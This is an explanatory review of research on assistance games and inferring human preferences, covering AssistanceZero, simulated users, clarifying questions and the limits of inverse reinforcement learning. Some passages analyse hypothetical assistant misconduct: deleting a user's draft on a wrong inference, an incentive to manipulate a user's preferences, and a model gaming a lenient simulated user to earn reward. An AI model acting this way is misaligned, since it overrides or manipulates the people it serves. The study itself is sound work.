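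Before each action in training, the assistant runs 100 simulations:

1. Choose an assistant action using the formula below.
2. Draw the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal prediction.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a situation it hasn't visited before, and use the value output to estimate the remaining reward.
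5. Use the result to update the average for every action along the way.

In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average result so far, and π is its probability under the policy. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this situation, and n is the number of those that chose this action. The second term favours actions that the policy gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets the weight of this term. After the simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often.

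Suppose an empty cell has a 70% chance of being wood in the finished house, a 20% chance of staying empty and a 10% chance of being stone. Placing wood there would earn 1 point if the cell should be wood, −1 if it should be empty and 0 if it should be stone, since the wrong material in a cell that needs a block leaves the house no closer to completion and no further from it. The expected reward is 0.5, so the block is worth placing. PPO would have used only the result of one attempt, which could have been −1.

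The training then minimizes this loss, averaged over the steps of a session:

L = λ₁ KL(search, policy) + λ₂ (value − later rewards)² − λ₃ log P(true house) + λ₄ KL(new goal prediction, old goal prediction) − λ₅ log P(person's action)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The λs are weights. The first term trains the policy to choose what the search chose, and the second trains the value output. The third is the loss used in amortization. The last trains the prediction of the person's actions.

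The fourth term keeps the network from adjusting too much to the most recent houses. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. Without a memory of earlier steps, the share fell to about zero, as expected when the clues to the goal are spread over a whole session.

### How much it helped

The table shows the results for 1,000 sessions with unfamiliar houses. The simulated person here was a network trained to imitate people.

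| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Turning the search off after training did not worsen the assistant's performance, because the policy had already learned to choose what the search would have chosen. The assistant could therefore act after a single pass through the network. This may not hold for very different buildings, since the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

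The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learn by imitation. The first, which resembles code autocomplete, learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, and acts only when confident. The second started from the first one's network and then learned to copy an expert human helper. With a more realistic simulated person, the two built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26% and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

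In one study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders and without knowing which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the expert-copying assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

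These results show that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals can produce a useful assistant. They are weaker evidence that assistance games work better than today's usual training. The imitator had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practised for millions of steps. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single action such as a step to the left.

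### Learning from corrections

AssistanceZero's responses to corrections impressed participants. In one session, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. It follows from predicting the person's goal and acting on the prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance the walls should be four blocks high and a 30% chance they should be three. Each block in the fourth row then has an expected reward of 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3), so building the row is a sensible gamble. Now the person breaks one of those blocks. Suppose the probability of their doing so is 0.2 if the walls should be three blocks high and 0.002 if they should be four. The probability of three then rises from 30% to 98%, and breaking each remaining block in the row has an expected reward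 of about 0.95.

One correction can fix a whole row because the network has learned that houses usually have level walls. The gamble makes sense only because a misplaced block loses only one point and takes one action to undo, whereas an assistant that sends emails can't take them back. The scoring also leaves out how annoying it is to keep correcting a helper.

### Choosing a simulated person

The researchers compared eight human models. Two had learned only to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version included some randomness to approximate a Boltzmann-rational person. Three learned to imitate recordings of people, one from people building alone, one from people building with a helper, and one from both. The other three each combined one of these imitators with planning, using a method called piKL.

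The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions trained on all the recordings. Prediction error measures how low a probability each model assigned to the actions of real people building alone. An error of 1.98 means a typical probability of about 14%, and 6.85 means about 0.1%.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
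| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too fast and predict people badly. The imitator predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because its errors accumulate. If, on 2% of steps, it does something no person would do, it has a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without such a mistake. Each mistake may put it in a situation that none of its recordings cover.

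piKL runs AlphaZero's kind of search with the imitator as the policy, so it looks ahead but mostly considers actions that a person might take. The constant *c* in the search formula sets the balance. At *c* = 10, the model built 60% of the house in five minutes, and at 50 it built 36%. The researchers chose 30 partly because it matched people's pace, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence that the model is right.

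A better test is whether an assistant trained with one simulated person can help the others. The researchers tried every pairing, and assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall. Those trained with the reward-based models did worst, probably because they had learned to expect efficient builders and couldn't interpret anyone who wandered or made mistakes.

The piKL models leave out some of the ways people help an observer infer their goals. They plan as if the assistant will do nothing, so they don't calculate which action would best show it the design. They may still pick up some of this behavior from the recordings, half of which include a human helper.

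### What it borrowed and what it paid

AssistanceZero uses several of the shortcuts people use to infer goals. It recognises goals in one step, relies on what houses tend to have in common, and lets the person correct its mistakes. It has no short list of complete goals, because it never has to identify a particular house. It also doesn't ask the person questions, although asking is the easiest way to get information.

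The assistant can guess quickly because much of the computation was done beforehand, in training. Training took 500 rounds of 64 steps in 256 copies of the game, or about 8.2 million steps. With 100 simulations per step, that is roughly 820 million simulations. This was feasible because the researchers had written a simplified version of Minecraft that runs about 100 times as fast as the original.

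The human recordings required few resources by comparison, only 18 sessions by five people. But four of the five had played Minecraft before, so the human model may describe beginners poorly.

The blueprint is the hardest part to reproduce elsewhere. Every training session needs a goal specified exactly in the simulator, both to score the assistant's actions and to train its goal prediction. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a difficult letter has no such exact specification of what they want.

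### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by treating chat messages as the actions and written task descriptions as the goals. One language model, possibly trained on real chats, would simulate the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task is done. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. Hiding some of the tests from the user would reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user would miss.

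The closest match so far is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, which takes its hidden goals from stored conversations. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

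They then had 283 people use the assistants for writing tasks and compare the replies. The assistant trained with the role-player did no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58%. The role-player's assistant seemed successful in training because it had adapted to an unusually cooperative partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that partner but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively.

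Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulated user more useful for training but didn't improve the role-playing one. As in Minecraft, the simulated person had to be based on records of real people, and a more capable model didn't make up for the lack of them.

Later work tries to make simulated users more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them on real conversations and the reasons people gave for their messages, then with reinforcement learning. The simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) produces a private reaction to each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. The aim is to match real people's ratings as well as their words.

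A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a small model for questions that made the true goal seem more probable:

reward = log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

If an answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The full version also adjusts for the length of the goal's description. When the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to vague questions, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask good ones, so the researchers used a stricter simulated user that answered only specific, relevant questions. The gain was small. For example, the success rate in one test on shopping and airline tasks rose from 15.4% to 17.8%.

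The image assistant in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* improved much more, and the improvement came from its questions rather than better guessing. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 14.8% of the hidden details before training and 13.6% after. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer and recovered fewer details. It had trained with a fixed number of questions, so it had no practice in deciding when to stop.

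*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains an assistant without reinforcement learning. A teacher model that can see the simulated user's state of mind writes the replies, and a student model learns to produce them without seeing it. One possible weakness is that the teacher doesn't need to ask what the user wants, so its replies may give the student few examples of good questions.

### Uncertainty without the training

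These training methods leave the assistant's uncertainty about the goal implicit. Other researchers represent it explicitly but don't train the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define an assistance game for conversations, with messages as actions and goals written in ordinary language. They say that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to such goals. One difficulty is that a written request has no fixed grid of cells to predict. Their own assistant looks only one question ahead.

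Ma and colleagues drop the assumption that the goal stays the same. Their example is a user who asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake should be vanilla and serve 12, and later rules out dairy. The assistant ranks its candidate goals by having a language model compare them in pairs, and it estimates how likely each goal is from its wins and losses.

In a test on 30 multiple-choice questions, ranking candidates by pairwise comparison always found the right answer when it was certain to be among 20 candidates, while asking a model for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. AssistanceZero largely avoids the problem of leaving out the right goal because its grid can represent any house that fits on the plot.

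Researchers have tried most parts of the proposed recipe, but in separate systems. Reinforcement learning has worked with a combination of conversations, hidden goals, simulated users based on real chats, and judges that know the goal. None of these systems adds AssistanceZero's central feature, a trained prediction of the goal that a search uses to choose actions. The judges in the 283-person study scored the quality of the replies, which is not quite the same as checking that the task was done. The assistants trained in that study and in the image study had 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, and neither study shows whether this kind of training makes an assistant less deceptive.

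*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that an assistant can't always learn the best way to help when an adversary can choose the person's preferences in response to earlier rounds.

### Helping without inferring the goal

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. The assistant doesn't try to infer what the programmer wants. Its training examples come from programs people have already written, so nobody has to label goals or rate answers.

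A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of the program to determine where an example should end. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running products are 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the example ends after the third piece, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

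In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted.

The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft also acted only when the next steps were predictable, and it built just 2.3% of the house. Code may suit this approach better because programs contain a lot of routine text. The approach limits how much an assistant can do. In the kitchen, it could fill the kettle but would have to let the friend choose between tea and coffee, even if she had reached for the tea tin every morning that week and would have welcomed the help.

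## Why cheap inference can recover the wrong preferences

Every morning a friend can choose tea or coffee, and she picks tea. Her choices suggest that she likes tea, but they would be the same if she disliked tea and always chose the option she liked least, or if she didn't care and picked tea out of habit. Inverse planning sets aside the last two explanations by assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Her choices can't test that assumption, because all three explanations predict them equally well.

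### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which is whatever process turns wants into actions, biases included. If π is everything the person would do, the observer has to find a pair for which

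p(R) = π

Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner will always turn it into the observed behaviour.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pick the highest reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Always take the tea tin | Tea |

Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder ambiguity, which more evidence can reduce. If someone makes tea in a kitchen with no coffee, an observer can't tell which she prefers, but can learn more by watching her in a kitchen that has both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that combining several environments narrows down the reward function. Observing more kitchens doesn't help distinguish the pairs in the table, because someone who always picks what she likes least does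 so in every kitchen, and her choices match those of a rational person with the opposite tastes.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A programmer can turn the rational tea lover into the perverse tea hater by reversing the sign of the reward and replacing "highest" with "lowest", which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation from habit is about as short as possible because it needs only a record of what she does and a reward of zero.

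The true explanation of a person's choices is probably longer, since it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. It would include many details like the effect of irrelevant numbers on how much people will pay for something, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument that the true explanation is longer is informal, but the near-tie in length between a reward function and its opposite has been proven for any programming language that can express the reversal briefly.

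People still manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't get from observation alone. People probably share these assumptions because they have the same kind of mind and often the same culture. Six-month-olds already expect agents to take efficient routes, and anyone who has been thirsty can guess why a friend fills a kettle. A machine benefits from these assumptions only if it acquires them too. The assumptions also vary from place to place. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

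Two explanations of an action can both assume that the person is rational and still attribute opposite goals to her. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. An observer who knew how she had estimated Bob's cards could tell which goal she had.

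### Which errors in the human model are harmless

An assistant has to assume something about how people act, and the assumption will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. If the observer assumes that people always choose perfectly, no error is harmless. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will still learn which actions are best if the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. But that observer will correctly rank all possible ways of acting only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, though the assumed β can be wrong.

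A wrong β only stretches or shrinks the rewards. If a friend chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time and β is 1, tea's reward is 2 higher than coffee's. An observer who assumes a β of 0.5 will put the gap at 4, but will still know that she prefers tea. The error could matter if the assistant compares the gap with a fixed penalty, such as one for asking her a question.

These guarantees hold for someone who wavers between options, but not for someone who usually picks the worse one, which a false belief or a strong temptation can make people do.

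None of the standard models is robust to an error in the transitions or in the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the resulting error in the inferred reward can be very large however close the assumed value is to the true one. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering the pantry and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel out (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't distinguish this reward function from one that ignores the pantry. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the trip is worth −10, which outweighs a cup of tea worth 5. An assistant that inferred this reward function would steer her away from the pantry even when the tea was in it.

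Nobody has preferences much like that, so an observer who considered only plausible reward functions could rule it out. Skalse and Abate agree that this might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is still among those considered.

They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. This can happen when the person is almost indifferent. Someone who drinks tea on 50.1% of mornings behaves almost exactly like someone who drinks coffee on 50.1%, but their rankings are opposite. The proof's measure of error ignores how strong a preference is, so mistaking one person for the other counts as a complete reversal, although neither would much mind getting the other drink.

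### When a better human model gives a better answer

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, a model of human behaviour can be almost right everywhere and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The proof assumes that the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

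The reassurance is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c is larger when behaviour singles out one reward more sharply. The limit holds only under strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as the reward for something rises, further increases must never make it more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that does not meet this condition.

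The bound shows that better models help, but it doesn't show that the error is small. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues' formula bounds the divergence at about 11 when there are five actions, the largest reward is 1, and the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.91. Even a model that picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to copy these players. As they gradually moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the network's play, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward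 function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed reward inference much more than people's biases did. An observer who knew the type of bias could infer rewards from biased people fairly well, and some biases even made this easier. One simulated person saw only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because she hadn't noticed a better one further away. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann rule concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

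The data can also be incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor's sensible decision can look like a mistake if the records omit something the doctor saw. Its method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a 2026 paper, notes that if training discounts every answer to a question that tends to trigger a bias, it also loses information from raters who avoided the bias.

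### Learning people's biases from data

Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than correcting for none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An assistant that attributes her lateness to a bias toward short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

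Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour, using a neural network that imitates planning. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested two different assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, the observer knew no rewards, but the network started as an optimal planner and then adapted. The demonstrators were 12 kinds of simulated agent in small grid worlds. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by pursuing the inferred reward function.

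| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting from optimal | Exact optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Gives in to temptation, with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
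| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurts more than learning the biases helps. That is true for the optimal demonstrator, but learning the biases did better on average. The exact planner's performance fell sharply when demonstrators made random errors, although an exact planner that allowed for such errors might have avoided this.

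A network that did not start out as an optimal planner learned reward functions worth only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that did start out as an optimal planner. Its planner and reward function together fit the behaviour, but the reward function was nearly useless. Testing an assistant on how well it predicts people would therefore miss this failure.

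Later work has mostly made the same two assumptions. The human model that worked best in Minecraft learned from people whose blueprint, and therefore whose rewards, the researchers knew. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that methods for learning a person's errors usually assume that the person's behaviour doesn't change over time.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biases can't be detected from actions alone. Suppose a woman uses two recipe sites whose recipes work 80% and 40% of the time, but she notices only half of the successes. To her, the sites seem to work 40% and 20% of the time, so she chooses just as an unbiased user would if those were the true rates. An assistant that sees only which site she picks can only guess which explanation is right.

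An assistant can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results they didn't expect, by making a trusted site fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will leave and a biased one will stay. Whether an assistant could detect the bias by watching alone is still an open question. The test wouldn't work for the woman who overlooks successes, because she sees failures as anyone else does. Few people would want an assistant that spoils their dinner to test them, and Biechy and colleagues also propose a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices.

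### A false belief that reverses the answer

An assistant that borrowed the human shortcut described in *Belief Neglect* could get a preference backwards. Suppose it starts out 70% sure that a friend prefers tea to coffee. When both drinks are available, she makes her favourite 90% of the time. She then makes coffee three mornings in a row. If the assistant ignores her beliefs, it multiplies 0.7 by 0.1³ for tea and 0.3 by 0.9³ for coffee, and becomes 99.7% sure that she prefers coffee.

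In fact, her flatmate refilled the empty tea tin while she was out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she still thinks it is empty, and that if she does, she would make coffee 95% of the time, whichever drink she prefers.

| What she prefers and believes | Starting probability | Probability of three coffees | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, knows there is some | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Tea, thinks the tin is empty | 0.35 | 0.857 | 0.300 |
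| Coffee, knows there is tea | 0.15 | 0.729 | 0.109 |
| Coffee, thinks the tin is empty | 0.15 | 0.857 | 0.129 |

The two rows for tea add up to 56%, so tea is still the better guess. After more mornings of the same behaviour, the first assistant becomes even more certain that she prefers coffee. The second gradually returns to its starting estimate of 70% for tea, because it becomes surer that she thinks the tin is empty, in which case her choice of coffee is weak evidence of her taste.

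The first assistant may also make its mistake harder to discover. If it stops buying tea, the tin will eventually be empty, and her false belief will become true. It could avoid all this by telling her there is tea. If she then made tea, the second assistant's estimate would rise to 92%.

Inferring beliefs as well as preferences helps only if the behaviour contains enough information about both. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists several methods that try to separate what people want from their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's beliefs about the world, too.

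Other shortcuts can mislead an assistant in similar ways. An assistant that assumes everybody plans only a few steps ahead may mistake a deliberate choice for an oversight. If it fills gaps in its knowledge of a user with the average user's tastes, much as people fill such gaps with their own, it will be most wrong about unusual users. A person who makes such a mistake can often see that a friend is disappointed, but an assistant that orders the shopping may get no such signal.

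### What someone wants now and what she wants for longer

An observer can correctly infer which drink someone wants this morning and still not know what they want over the long run. Shah and colleagues give a standard example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some of them take the $100. An observer who sees only that last choice might conclude that they don't value the extra $10, though they did when both payments were a month away and may again tomorrow.

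People who know they give in to temptation plan around it. One of Shah and colleagues' simulated agents took a longer and riskier route to avoid passing a small reward that would have tempted it to stop. A woman who walks home the long way to avoid the bakery is doing the same. An assistant that expects people to act efficiently might think she likes the walk, or suggest the shorter route past the bakery.

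For this reason, *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) argues that what people click on doesn't reliably show what they want. It cites a study of Twitter in which people were more satisfied with political posts chosen using their stated preferences than with those chosen using their past engagement. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) adds that something unpleasant can be good for a person in the long run, so an assistant that tries to maximise satisfaction after each reply may have the wrong goal.

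Asking people about their lasting goals introduces other errors. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) tested a system that infers life goals from everyday computer use and lets the user correct them. Several participants accepted its suggestions without checking the evidence because they found them flattering. Some also behaved like the person they wanted the system to see, which would lead it to infer the goals they aspired to rather than those they acted on.

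Some preferences do seem to last. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up in 2025 with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. The share using AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92% agreed that their old description still held. Seeing their own words probably made people more likely to agree, and a general wish for honest answers should last longer than a taste in restaurants.

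### When the assistant changes what people want

An assistant can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process (MDP) so that the person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. The same event can then be good according to the person's old preferences but bad according to the new ones, so the model needs a rule for deciding which preferences count. The paper compares eight possible rules. Each either permits some undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

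Armstrong and Mindermann show why uncertainty about a person's preferences doesn't remove an assistant's incentive to change them. Suppose an ordinary evening is worth 10 to a user, but an assistant could persuade her to spend it watching videos instead. That is worth 4 by her present preferences and 100 by the preferences she would have afterwards, because she would have become very easy to please. If the assistant assigns only a 10% probability to the new preferences being the ones that count, persuading her has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6, which is more than 10.

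Some evidence suggests that ordinary use shifts preferences, though it concerns what people think of AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of people who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over a month of daily AI use. The change was concentrated among those whose conversations were personal or open-ended. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people ask a language model for advice on five days. Several changes over that time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, so turning off personalisation would not necessarily prevent them.

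Nobody in these studies set out to change the participants' preferences, and some of the changes may be welcome. A person who learns to like jazz from a friend doesn't usually feel manipulated. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so it makes little sense to demand that an assistant leave them unchanged. But a high satisfaction score doesn't show whether the assistant met a user's wishes or changed them into something easier to meet.

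### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI should meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. It rejects preferences as the foundation of alignment, whether the AI is meant to maximise the satisfaction of one user's preferences or some total across many people. Preferences come from people's values and reasons, and can be uninformed, hostile to others or in conflict. A good assistant wouldn't persuade a user to want less, even if that made her more satisfied.

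The proposal gives an assistant a reason not to act on some of the wants it infers. But a good assistant still has to infer which drink she would like, and its designers still have to decide how much her behaviour reveals about this.

The best defence of reward inference is that every alternative also depends on a view of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. An assistant that imitates people copies their mistakes, and one that follows instructions has to guess what the speaker meant. Reward inference at least makes the assumption explicit, so researchers can test and improve it. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that, under ordinary conditions, improving it makes the inferred rewards more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few basic assumptions about people, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

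An assistant can also be useful without a complete reward function, because it only has to choose well among its available actions and can ask when the choice is close. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result that fits this aim. If a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective but acts as someone with a nearby reward function would, then with enough data the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's own behaviour does.

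The friend who believes the tea tin is empty is more than slightly mistaken in this sense, because the reward function that best fits her behaviour ranks coffee first. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator's preferences don't change while the learner observes. It therefore supports letting an assistant choose her drink this morning more strongly than letting it decide, over several years of daily use, what kind of life she would like.
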